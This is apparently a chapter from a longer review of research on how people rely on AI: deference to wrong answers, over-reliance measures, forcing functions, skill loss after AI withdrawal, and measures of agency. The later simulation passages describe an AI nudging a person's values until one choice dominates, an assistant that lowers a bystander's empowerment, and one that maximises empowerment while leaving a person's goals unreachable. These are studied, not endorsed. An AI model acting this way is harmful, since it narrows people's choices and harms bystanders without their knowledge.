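People can also decline to answer, but an assistant that always has an answer may make them less likely to. Marcoccia and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people, published in July 2026. Participants answered six questions about small details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always say they didn't know. Some could consult Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that the researchers chose partly because it almost always got these questions wrong.

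In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions without AI and 6 per cent with it. In a repeat of the experiment with recorded wrong answers, the figures were 44 and 3 per cent. In the later experiments, some participants also gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, but lost nothing for declining. In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it.

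| Experiment | Paid for accuracy? | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Study 2 | No | 17 | 1 | 28 | 10 |
| Study 2 | Yes | 21 | 2 | 33 | 17 |
| Study 3 | No | 32 | 2 | 28 | 11 |
| Study 3 | Yes | 41 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| Study 4 | No | 35 | 1 | 27 | 7 |
| Study 4 | Yes | 39 | 7 | 27 | 14 |

The drop in "I don't know" answers is not a loss in itself, because people who hear an answer from a source they trust have a reason to stop saying it. The drop in correct answers is more worrying, because some people gave up answers they would have got right. Confidence rose at the same time. In Study 2, unpaid participants rated their confidence at 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

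The payments allow this to be measured in money. Declining a question cost participants nothing, and an answer was worth giving only if it was more likely to be right than wrong. In Study 3, paid participants without AI got 27 per cent of the questions right and 32 per cent wrong, losing about half a cent per question. Those with AI got 16 per cent right and 76 per cent wrong, losing about 6 cents per question.

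Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on people's willingness to decline, but they found no evidence of this in any of the three experiments. Payment did make people more careful in other ways. In Study 3, for example, it reduced how often they asked the AI from 5.3 to 4.5 times out of six. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI changes people's willingness to withhold judgement but not their capacity. That is plausible, but they did not test what people do once the AI is gone.

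They also did not test an AI that is usually right. When they put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in July 2026, all three failed on the hardest question but were frequently correct on the others, so people who defer to those models would often be right to do so. The experiments show that people will accept an unreliable source's answer instead of saying "I don't know" when they have no warning that it is unreliable, but not how often this happens with everyday assistants.

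### When reliance becomes over-reliance

Suppose an AI is right 90 per cent of the time and Ruth is right 60 per cent of the time, and she can't tell which of its answers are wrong. She will be right 90 per cent of the time if she always follows it, but only 75 per cent of the time if she follows it on a random half of the questions. Always following it is her best policy, even though it means accepting all its mistakes. Her relative self-reliance would be zero, but she would not be over-relying. Schemmer and colleagues accept this point and apply their rates to tasks where people have some chance of spotting the errors.

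The answer changes if Ruth can recognise the questions on which she knows better. Suppose a tenth of the questions are about her own family, and she gets 80 per cent of those right while the AI gets 40 per cent. If she trusted herself on family questions and the AI on the rest, she would be right 94 per cent of the time. Always following the AI would then be over-reliance, and would lower her accuracy by 4 percentage points.

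*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) turns this reasoning into a general method. It defines a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI. It compares this level with that of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, knows how reliable the person and the AI are, and makes the best possible use of that knowledge. People over-rely if they follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would, and under-rely if they follow it less often.

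The invented group that disagreed with an AI on 60 questions switched to the AI's answer on 30 of the 40 where the AI was right and on 12 of the 20 where it was wrong. They therefore followed the AI on 42 of the 60 questions, a reliance level of 70 per cent.

| How the group settles the 60 disagreements | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| Always keep their own answer | 20 |
| Follow the AI on 42, as they actually did | 38 |
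| Always follow the AI | 40 |
| Follow the AI on 42, choosing the best 42 | 58 |
| Follow the AI only when it is right | 60 |

Whether the group relied on the AI too much or too little depends on what people could have known. If nothing about the questions could reveal which side was right, the ideal decision-maker would follow the AI on all 60, so the group under-relied, even though it accepted 12 wrong answers. If the questions contained enough information to settle every case, the ideal decision-maker would follow the AI on only 40, so the group over-relied slightly.

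Guo and colleagues also distinguish "reliance loss", which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, from "discrimination loss", which comes from following it on the wrong occasions. If the group had known every answer when choosing whether to follow the AI, it could have got 60 questions right by following it on 40, but only 58 by following it on 42. The group followed it on 42 and got 38 right, so its reliance loss was 2 correct answers and its discrimination loss was 20. Telling this group to trust the AI less would barely help, since nearly all of its loss comes from poor discrimination.

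Guo and colleagues found this pattern when they reanalysed an earlier experiment with questions from an American law school admission test. Participants had followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this hurt their performance much less than accepting its advice on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that always following it would have produced better results than almost anything they did. These results depend on an estimate of what an ideal decision-maker could have known. The main estimate is generous because it treats every outcome as predictable from the details of the case, but Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions with a more cautious one.

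Shaw and Nave's results look different against this benchmark. Their assistant was right about half the time and people working alone were right 45.8 per cent of the time, so someone who followed it blindly would have done slightly better than the average person without it. Access to the assistant also made people slightly more accurate on average. In the first experiment, people with the assistant solved about 51 per cent of the problems. In the second, people without a time limit solved 51.9 per cent with the assistant available and 46.9 per cent unaided, while under time pressure the figures were 38.9 and 32.6 per cent. Only the participants with incentives and feedback gained nothing from the assistant, solving 63.3 per cent with it and 64.2 per cent unaided.

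Many of these participants probably still over-relied on the assistant, because they could have checked its answers. Each problem contained everything needed to solve it, and incentives and feedback raised unaided accuracy by more than 20 points, so many people could have answered better than they did. But checking takes effort, and nobody had told them that the assistant would be wrong half the time. Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational" and that deferring to a statistically superior system may be optimal. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), an account of the research from their own business school, makes the same point about well-defined tasks where AI is more accurate.

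By this benchmark, the film questions are a clearer case of over-reliance. An ideal decision-maker who knew that the AI was almost always wrong would have ignored it. The participants didn't know that, and they got no feedback that could have shown them. They wrongly assumed that the AI was reliable, which would be a reasonable assumption about many assistants and many questions.

People can also answer accurately without exercising much agency. If Ruth always follows an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time, she isn't over-relying on it, but she isn't judging individual questions either. Her only judgement is that the AI is a good source. Whether she is still exercising that judgement depends on what she would do if the AI got worse. An experiment could test this by lowering the AI's accuracy halfway through and checking whether people follow it less. Shaw and Nave's third experiment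 offers some evidence, since the participants who could see the assistant's mistakes overrode it twice as often, though they still followed more than half of its wrong answers.

### Making people think first

If people accept wrong answers because they don't stop to think, an interface could make them pause and think. Researchers call such interventions cognitive forcing functions. An assistant might withhold its advice until the user has committed to an answer, or ask the user why its suggestion could be wrong. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, which use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for the same purpose.

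*AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises the evidence on forcing functions. In single decisions, they have reduced uncritical acceptance of AI advice more reliably than explanations have. But in an experiment where 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence, three different forcing functions failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. These people probably need the most help, since Shaw and Nave found that they were also more prone to follow wrong answers. Some researchers have found that forcing functions can make people defer to automation more (*Who Does What?*, 2026).

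*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which users found the most effective prompts frustrating or cumbersome. A company that wants people to keep using its assistant therefore has a reason to leave such prompts out.

Explanations are less annoying, but they don't always help. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people overrode wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, which was not a reliable difference. Giving people less help doesn't reliably reduce over-reliance either. In another study that *AI Watchdog* cites, partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but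 complete solutions reduced it more.

A forcing function can also make people reject good advice. If Ruth follows an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time, and a prompt makes her reject half of its answers at random, her accuracy falls from 90 to 75 per cent. An experimenter who counted only the wrong answers she accepted would report that the prompt halved her over-reliance. A useful prompt has to help people tell good advice from bad, as Shaw and Nave's combination of incentives and feedback did. Guo and colleagues suggest matching the remedy to the cause. People who misjudge how reliable the AI is may need to see its track record, while those who know its record but don't weigh its advice may benefit from a forcing function.

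Almost all of this evidence concerns single decisions. *AI Watchdog* reports that there were no known tests of forcing functions as a defence against manipulative design in longer AI conversations. A prompt that makes Ruth pause over one answer may do little in a half-hour conversation about her sister, where no single message contains the decision.

The standard advice protocol is itself a forcing function, because it makes people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. It may therefore underestimate how far people follow an AI in ordinary use, where they can ask it before thinking about the question. In one experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. The original researchers found no clear difference in accuracy between those who made a prediction before seeing the AI's and those who saw it straight away. Guo and colleagues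 think that conclusion should be re-examined. Researchers can check for an underestimate in their own task by asking only a random half of the participants for a first answer and comparing how often each half ends up agreeing with the AI.

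## Taking the AI away to see what people can still do

People who get help with every answer may end up less able to manage alone. A withdrawal test measures this by taking the AI away, and several such tests have found a loss. Most of the losses are modest, and much of one prominent estimate is due to a flaw in how the researchers chose which participants to count. In at least one trial, the people who had used AI did better.

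### The stages of a withdrawal test

In a full test, everyone first takes a pretest without help, so that researchers can check that the groups start with similar skills. Participants then practise either with an AI or alone, depending on random assignment. The researchers remove the AI without announcing when, so that nobody can prepare, and everyone takes the same test unaided. For example, one participant might write ten difficult messages with an AI while another writes ten alone. Both would then answer the same three messages without help.

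We could learn little from Ruth's ten assisted messages about how she would do on the last three. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), an experiment with a board game, players with an AI held an average of 27.3 of the 64 discs at the end of the assisted round, against 21.5 for players without one. The players who had used the AI had no reliable advantage in later rounds without help, and the better they had done with the AI, the worse they tended to do without it (a correlation of −0.31).

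*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three withdrawal tests with 1,222 people in total. It uses the solve rate, the share of test problems a person gets right, as a measure of ability to do the task. It uses the skip rate, the share a person passes over by clicking a "skip" button, as a measure of persistence. Participants earned a flat fee and lost nothing for a wrong answer, so anyone who skipped had chosen not to try.

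Liu and colleagues call skipping a measure of persistence "independent of ability", which is too strong. People are more likely to give up on problems they can't do, and someone who struggles for five minutes before skipping counts the same as someone who skips at once. The solve rate also depends on motivation as well as ability, because a skipped problem counts as wrong.

### An exclusion rule that hid weak participants

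In the first experiment, 354 people in the United States worked on 12 fraction problems that got progressively harder. Some had an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. It already had each problem and its solution, so they could get the answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant and set three more problems. People who had used it solved 57% of these on average, compared with 73% for the control group, and skipped 20%, compared with 11%. The session took about 13 minutes.

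These figures exclude participants who failed an attention check or solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, because Liu and colleagues wanted to compare people who could do basic fractions. The rule worked as intended in the control group, but in the AI group someone who couldn't add two fractions could pass by copying the assistant's answers.

| | Control group | AI group |
| --- | --- | --- |
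| Started | 163 | 191 |
| Excluded | 41 (25 per cent) | 6 (3 per cent) |
| Kept | 122 | 185 |

Because the groups were random, about a quarter of the AI group, or 48 people, would probably have failed the same rule if they had practised alone. The rule removed only 6 of them, so about 42 people stayed in the AI group even though similar people had been removed from the control group.

Suppose the AI did no harm at all. The other 143 people in the AI group would then do as well as the controls and solve 0.73 of the test problems. If the 42 weak participants solved 0.10, the average for the whole AI group would be

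(143 × 0.73 + 42 × 0.10) / 185 = 0.59

That is very close to the 0.57 Liu and colleagues observed. If the weak participants solved 0.20 of the problems, the average would be 0.61, and the exclusion rule would still explain three quarters of the gap. The rule could also inflate the difference in skipping, because it excluded controls who skipped most of the practice problems, while equally unmotivated people with an assistant could get through by asking it. The first experiment is therefore very weak evidence that AI harmed anyone, even though its result is highly statistically significant.

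### The repaired experiment

Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and designed a second experiment to fix it. They gave 667 people three easy fraction problems before anyone had help, and excluded those who solved none. This exclusion and the attention check together removed 12 per cent of the AI group and 13 per cent of the control group, so the groups remained comparable.

They also gave the control group a sidebar. In the first experiment, only the AI group had one, so only that group saw part of the screen vanish before the test. The controls' sidebar contained worked solutions to the three pretest problems and vanished at the same point as the AI group's. The controls had already seen these solutions, so the sidebar gave them no new information.

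The effect shrank to about a third of its earlier size, to −0.19 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.36 to −0.03). The AI group solved 71 per cent of the test problems and the controls 77 per cent, or one fewer correct answer for roughly every six people. The AI group skipped 10 per cent of the problems and the controls 7 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of the problems they attempted, the AI group got about 79 per cent right and the controls 83 per cent.

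Even the smaller effect may be slightly overstated, because the controls did a little better on the pretest. The averages that Liu and colleagues report for different kinds of users imply that the AI group's solve rate fell by about 3.5 percentage points between the pretest and the test, while the controls' rose by 1, so the gap is between 4 and 5 points instead of 6. But the gap remained among people who had solved all three pretest problems (0.78 for the AI group against 0.85 for the controls).

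The third experiment tested reading comprehension. The 201 participants read pairs of short texts and chose how the writer of one text would respond to the other. After five practice questions, the AI group correctly answered an average of 76% of the three test questions, compared with 89% for the controls. The AI group also skipped 8% of them, compared with 1% for the controls. An answer given in under five seconds counted as a skip. This is the best evidence in the paper that AI help reduces persistence. But the pretest was a single four-option question, which a guesser would pass a quarter of the time, so it was a weak check on whether the groups were equally good readers.

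### Asking for answers and asking for hints

After the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the assistant. The losses were concentrated among people who had used it to get answers directly.

| Use of the assistant | People | Solved | Skipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mainly for direct answers | 189 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 0.76 | 0.05 |
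| Not at all | 37 | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| Control group | 277 | 0.77 | 0.07 |

Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the results don't establish that asking for answers causes the harm or that asking for hints avoids it. People who ask for hints may be more interested in learning or more skilled to begin with. The groups did not differ significantly on the pretest, but three easy problems are a weak measure of skill and don't measure interest at all.

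People who had the assistant but ignored it solved 89% of the problems, compared with 77% for the controls, although both groups had practised alone. The assistant can hardly have taught them anything, since they didn't use it. Some of the difference may be chance, because only 37 people ignored the assistant, but the most likely explanation is that people who were good at fractions saw no need for help. If so, those who asked for answers would have done worse than average even without an assistant.

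In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. The same caution applies here, because people chose for themselves whether to ask. The experiment did randomise how much AI help cost, so comparing people who faced different costs would be a fairer test.

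### Assistants that give hints

Researchers have to assign the kind of help at random to find out whether it matters. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) did this with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and pupils practised and then took an exam without notes or laptops. Some classes practised with their books, some with a plain chat assistant built on GPT-4, and some with a version instructed to give hints and withhold the answer.

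The plain assistant raised practice scores by 48 per cent and the tutoring version raised them by 127 per cent. On the exam, pupils who had used the tutor did about as well as the control group, while those who had used the plain assistant scored 17 per cent lower. These percentages are relative to low scores. The control group averaged 32.1 out of 100 on the exam, according to the working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, so pupils who had used the plain assistant scored 5.4 points lower. This is about a fifth of a standard deviation, almost the same size of effect as in the second experiment by Liu and colleagues.

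Unlike the plain assistant, the tutor also had the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes. The plain assistant gave a correct answer only 51 per cent of the time when the researchers asked it for one, so its errors may have misled pupils. To check, Bastani and colleagues matched each exam problem with the similar problem that pupils had practised, and tested whether the plain assistant did more harm where it had often got the practice problem wrong. They found no clear sign of this for errors of reasoning, which were by far the most common, and only a weak sign for errors of arithmetic. They conclude that pupils mainly used the assistant as a "crutch". Pupils with the plain assistant did not think they had learned less, and those with the tutor wrongly thought they had done better on the exam.

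### Learning something new with an AI

In these mathematics experiments, people practised skills they had already encountered. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied people learning something new. They had 52 software developers complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library none had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on Trio without using AI.

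The developers with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, an effect size of 0.74. With 26 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly be between about 0.2 and 1.3. The group with the assistant was not significantly faster either, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes composing questions. The paper gives the loss as 17 per cent, the same figure that Bastani and colleagues report, but it was nearly four times as large as theirs relative to how much people's scores varied.

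Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the participants' screens and grouped the assistant's users by six patterns of use. Four people who handed over all the coding averaged 39 per cent on the quiz. Seven who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65 per cent, and two who had the assistant write code and then asked it about that code averaged 86 per cent. These groups are very small, and the developers chose how to use the assistant, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one between answer-seekers and hint-seekers.

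In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 per cent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After a stricter warning, about 25 per cent still did. When people in the control group secretly use AI, the measured difference between the groups will usually be smaller than the real effect of using it. The researchers moved to another recruitment platform where they could check screen recordings.

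In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that access to AI improved students' later performance without it. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half could use ChatGPT or similar tools. Immediately afterwards, all the students took a test without AI. Those who had been allowed to use AI got 63.5 per cent of the questions right, compared with 56.3 per cent for the others. A week later, their lead had fallen from 7.2 to 3.9 percentage points, and the smaller lead narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The essays they wrote without AI at that point were also somewhat better, with similar uncertainty.

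Some of the immediate gain may have come from cheating. Students in the AI group broke the rules of the first test more often, and leaving out those who admitted it roughly halves that gain. But nobody broke the rules on the test a week later, so cheating does not explain the gain that remained by then.

Both groups studied for about the same time, but students with AI spent less of it writing and more reading and searching. Most used the AI to explain concepts. The few who had it do the work for them handed in much better essays than the control group on the first day, but a week later their unaided essays were no better than the control group's. Here too, students chose how to use the AI.

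| Trial | Effect on unaided performance, in standard deviations |
| --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues, fractions with a pretest | −0.19 |
| Liu and colleagues, reading | −0.42 |
| Bastani and colleagues, plain assistant | −0.19 |
| Bastani and colleagues, tutoring assistant | −0.01 |
| Shen and Tamkin, programming | −0.74 |
| Contractor and Reyes, same day | +0.28 |
| Contractor and Reyes, a week later | +0.21 |

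The trials differ in too many ways for the table to show what makes AI help or harm learning. The subject may matter, because fractions and programming require practice, which an assistant can take over, while a student who has never heard of gene editing first needs an explanation. The purpose of the session may matter too. Shen and Tamkin told developers to finish as fast as they could, whereas Contractor and Reyes told students that their task was to learn and rewarded them for correct test answers.

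The negative results are not typical. Contractor and Reyes combined 14 other studies of AI and learning and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations, though many studies in this field test assistants adapted for teaching. They also identified six experiments that randomly steered learners towards different ways of using the same AI. In four, including the one by Bastani and colleagues, steering people away from having the AI do the work raised later test scores. In the other two, it made no clear difference. These experiments are better evidence that the kind of help matters than any comparison between people who chose how to use an assistant.

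### Less practice, annoyance or contrast

Researchers cannot tell from a low score alone why people did badly after the AI was taken away. The simplest explanation is that they had practised less. In both fraction experiments, the first test problem, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had also been a practice problem. People in the control group had either solved it themselves or seen the solution after getting it wrong, while people who copied the assistant's answer may have done neither.

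Struggling with a problem is also part of learning from it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes research on "desirable difficulties", which found that people often remember more of what they learn when practice feels harder. This fits the results of Shen and Tamkin, whose control group ran into more errors while coding and had its largest advantage on questions about finding errors. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) also links AI to less study time on mathematics problems and less knowledge afterwards, based on millions of records from a commercial learning platform.

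Missed practice is still a loss of agency as defined here, since people would have been more capable without the AI, but it is different from losing a skill they already had. Liu and colleagues warn that AI may be "eroding" human capabilities, and point out that people who asked for direct answers did worse on the test than on their own pretest. But the pretest had only one-step problems, and two of the three test problems were harder, so a lower score doesn't show that anyone's skill had declined. A third group that spent the practice period on something unrelated could help separate missed practice from other harm. If this group did as badly as the AI group, the AI had only replaced practice, but if it did better, the AI had done some further harm.

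People may also do badly because they are annoyed at losing the AI. Liu and colleagues told the AI group that the assistant would be unavailable for some problems, but not which ones. The matched sidebar doesn't rule out annoyance, because losing three solutions you have already seen is quite different from losing an assistant that answers everything. Annoyance is a less likely explanation for the results in Turkey, where every session ended with an exam without laptops that counted towards pupils' grades.

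Liu and colleagues suggest a contrast effect, in which people who have been getting answers in seconds may come to expect that speed and find ordinary effort slow and unpleasant. They also suggest that people who never work alone don't find out what they are capable of. They measured neither, and they tested people immediately, when both annoyance and contrast would be strongest. Paying people for correct answers on the final test would help separate these explanations. If payment closed the gap, it would show that the AI group had been less willing to try rather than less able.

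Delayed tests also help, because annoyance and contrast should fade with time, but missed learning should persist. Fan describes a trial by Barcaui with 120 people, in which those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than the control group on a surprise test 45 days later. After that long, a passing mood is unlikely to explain the gap. But such results are few, and *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) concludes that the trials on mathematics, reading and programming do not by themselves establish a durable loss of skill. It also cites research that found no later decline after AI help.

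### If the AI is always there

Poor performance without an AI matters less if people never have to work without one. Liu and colleagues accept that people could leave fractions to a tool, but say that children who never master fractions can't go on to algebra. That argument applies much less to the adults in their experiments than to children who are still learning.

For adults, a better reason to keep a skill is that they need it to check the AI's work. For this reason, Shen and Tamkin's quiz tested whether developers could read code, explain it and find errors in it, but not whether they could write it. Anthropic, which supported the research, argues that people will still need such skills to catch errors and oversee AI in high-stakes settings.

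A withdrawal test measures only indirectly how well people can check an AI's answers, because it takes those answers away. Researchers could instead give the assistant back for the final test and plant errors in its answers. If people who had practised with AI caught as many errors as the control group, their lower unaided scores would matter little for supervising it. If they caught fewer, they would be worse off even with the assistant available.

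Being able to work without AI also gives people a choice. If Ruth can write her own letters, she can turn down her assistant's drafts, or cancel the service when the price goes up. Otherwise, she has to take what it offers. The same is true of a doctor who can no longer spot polyps in a colonoscopy without AI, or a developer who won't write code without it.

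## Measuring lost options: formal models, simulations and chess

Someone who has to take whatever an assistant offers has lost options, even if the assistant's work is good. Because people's choices don't reveal what else they could have chosen, some researchers define options mathematically and count them with and without an AI. These counts are less exact than they look because they depend on what the researcher treats as an option. People with fewer options also sometimes do better.

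### Adding up a person's goals

Mitelut and colleagues define a person's agency at a given moment as the summed value of the goals open to them:

F = Σ f(g)

Here g is a goal that would promote the person's well-being, and f(g) measures both the goal's long-term value and the person's ability to achieve it. An AI's action reduces agency if it lowers F.

Suppose Ruth has three goals in the dispute with her landlord. Getting her deposit back scores 5, staying on good terms with him scores 4, and settling the matter before she moves scores 3, so F = 12. Her assistant then writes a stern letter. The score for the deposit rises to 8, the score for good terms falls to 2, and the score for settling before she moves stays at 3. F is now 13, so her agency has grown by this measure, although the score for one of her goals has halved.

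Mitelut and colleagues multiply the new value of any goal that has lost value by a weight, ζ (zeta), to stop gains in one goal from offsetting losses in another. They don't say how large ζ should be. If it is 0.25, Ruth's total after the letter is 8 + (0.25 × 2) + 3 = 11.5, which is less than 12, so the letter now counts as a loss.

This penalty has no effect when a goal disappears completely, which is the case Mitelut and colleagues introduced it to penalize. Suppose a harsher letter raises the deposit goal to 10 and destroys any chance of good terms. Ruth's total is then 10 + (ζ × 0) + 3 = 13, whatever ζ is, so the letter still counts as a gain. Subtracting the value lost would work better, giving the harsher letter a score of 13 − 4 = 9.

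Nobody knows f, which is a bigger obstacle for experiments. Researchers could ask people to list their goals and rate the importance and chances of each, but people can't list a goal they have stopped thinking about. Mitelut and colleagues accept that people sometimes misjudge what a goal is worth, and that calculating an action's effects on everyone's goals may be intractable. They suggest checking an AI's actions against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a practical shortcut. That might catch gross violations, but it would hardly detect the effects of smaller actions, such as writing a stern letter to a landlord.

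### A small nudge, repeated

Mitelut and colleagues also ran computer simulations to show how an AI that only tries to help could still remove options. In the simplest one, a simulated person chooses at random among four actions 10,000 times. The actions give different numbers of points with different probabilities, but each averages 1 point per try. An AI watches and estimates which action is best.

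| Chance of a payoff (per cent) | Payoff | Average per try | Time the AI ranked it best (per cent) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 23 |
| 25 | 4 | 1 | 28 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 31 |
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 18 |

An AI with no bias would rank each action best 25 per cent of the time. The actual percentages differ because, after each try, the AI moves its estimate for that action a tenth of the way towards the latest payoff. A win on the riskiest action therefore adds about 10 points to its estimate. Each failure then cuts the estimate by a tenth, so it falls back below 1 after about 22 failures. Wins come about 100 tries apart on average, so the action looks good only about a fifth of the time.

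The simulated person has lost nothing at this stage, because they ignore the AI. The AI's preferences are also easy to fix, as Mitelut and colleagues acknowledge. For example, the AI could report a tie when its estimates are close.

In the later simulations, the value the person places on each action can change. When only random influences from the outside world changed these values, the person still used all four actions about equally after 10,000 steps. Mitelut and colleagues then added an AI that recommended the action it thought the person valued most and slightly raised that action's value. This increase was only 1/200 the size of the random influence, yet one action came to dominate. Choices narrowed less when the AI knew only the person's original values. A hard limit on how far the AI could shift any value preserved the range of choices, which they call a "trivial result".

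A tiny nudge can matter because random steps tend to cancel out, while steps in the same direction add up. If each random step moves a value up or down by 1 unit, the value is typically about √N units from where it started after N steps. A nudge of 1/200 of a unit at every step moves it N/200 units over those N steps.

| Steps | Typical random drift | Total steady nudge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10 | 0.5 |
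| 10,000 | 100 | 50 |
| 40,000 | 200 | 200 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |

After 10,000 steps, the AI's nudges in this example add up to only half the typical drift. But the AI nudges whichever action is already ahead, so it can make a chance lead last.

Much of this result is built into the assumptions. Every recommendation changes what the person values, the AI always favours the current leader, and nothing pulls the values back. If boredom or experience instead returned each value 1 per cent of the way to its original level at every step, the nudge could never add more than half a unit. At that point the pull back (1 per cent of 0.5) would equal the push forward (1/200). Random drift would settle at about 7 units, so the nudge would hardly matter however long the simulation ran. This simulation can't show whether an AI's influence on real people accumulates or fades, but experiments on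 feedback loops in human judgement can.

The simulated person also may not have lost anything. All four actions are still available, and the person collects more reward than without the AI, because the AI has raised the value of the favourite. Someone who discovers a walk they love and stops taking three others would produce the same data. To distinguish that from a loss of agency, researchers would have to know whether the person would still choose the favourite without the AI's influence.

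### Counting options in bits

Another measure, empowerment, doesn't require knowing people's goals. It comes from information theory and measures how much an agent's actions can influence its future states. In the simplest case, described in *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026), each action has only one possible result, and empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. Eight reachable states give log₂ 8 = 3 bits, because three yes-or-no choices are enough to pick one of eight. Two states give 1 bit, and a single state gives 0. If Ruth's employer cuts the replies she can send from eight to two, she loses 2 bits of empowerment.

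Only outcomes that depend on the agent's actions count towards empowerment. Suppose a machine has two buttons, and each turns on a red or a green light at random. Two outcomes are possible, but the user's empowerment is 0 bits because the choice of button makes no difference. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) connects this idea with research on "learned helplessness", according to which being forced into situations where one's actions have random effects or no effect can harm mental health.

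Empowerment describes what people could do. To describe the variety in what they actually do, researchers use entropy, which *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the field, explains as the average surprise at an outcome:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of the time a person makes each choice. A chess player who uses four openings equally often has an entropy of 2 bits. If the player instead uses one of them in 85 per cent of games and each of the others in 5 per cent, the entropy is about 0.85 bits, although the player still knows four openings. If Ruth can send eight different replies but always sends the same one, her empowerment is 3 bits and her entropy is 0.

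Estimating entropy accurately takes a fair amount of data. A player who is equally likely to choose any of four openings has a true entropy of 2 bits, but will score about 1.9 on average over 20 games, because chance makes some openings more common in a short run. Comparing 20 games before an intervention with 200 games after it would therefore show a small gain in variety even if nothing had changed. *Quantifying human performance in chess* (2022) used entropy to measure the variety of players' openings on the website Lichess, using a database of 123 million games.

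Empowerment measured in bits also has to be compared with a baseline. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, subtract the empowerment a person has with a given assistant from what they would have with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. They simulated an assistant that helped one user in a small grid world by moving boxes, with a bystander nearby. The assistant learned to increase the user's empowerment, but in 27 to 96 per cent of the layouts, depending on the conditions, it reduced the bystander's, a loss that measuring only the user would have missed.

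However, Yang and colleagues calculate empowerment from the actions people take, not from all the actions they could take. A person who always makes the same choice in the same situation scores zero, however many alternatives they have. Their measure is therefore closer to entropy than to a count of options.

### What a count of options leaves out

Counting options gives worthless ones the same weight as valuable ones. White has 20 legal first moves in chess, which would give an entropy of 4.32 bits if players used them equally. According to *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), the entropy for top players at the end of the twentieth century was 1.87 bits, about the same as choosing equally among three or four moves. These players could still make the other moves but mostly thought them weaker. The range of moves players choose can widen or narrow as they improve. The entropy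 of human first moves has risen over the past five centuries, while that of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, fell as it trained.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which the number of histories a person can produce is a very poor measure of their ability to reach their goals. The person has four possible goals and three turns. One interface gives them seven switches that are unrelated to any of the goals. On each turn they can flip one switch or do nothing, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. Another interface lets them reach one of the four goals on one of the three turns, or none at all, which gives 13 histories, or 3.7 bits. An assistant trained to maximise empowerment would choose the switches, leaving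 the person unable to reach any of their goals.

This matters because researchers already train assistants to increase empowerment. *AvE* (2020) tested the idea with real users in a simulated remote-control task. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes an assistant that learns to complete text only up to the person's next decision point. Such an assistant might write the routine opening of Ruth's letter and stop where she has to decide whether to refuse or apologise. The design is sensible, but whether it serves her depends on whether she cares about the decisions it leaves her.

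Another fault appears if someone swaps the connections between a person's requests and the results. Suppose an interface gives people the outcome they ask for 90 per cent of the time and otherwise fails. After the swap, it gives them the opposite outcome 90 per cent of the time. Their actions have as much influence as before, and an observer could still work out from the results what they asked for, but they never get what they want. Real users would probably notice such a simple swap and ask for the opposite, but might not notice a subtler mismatch.

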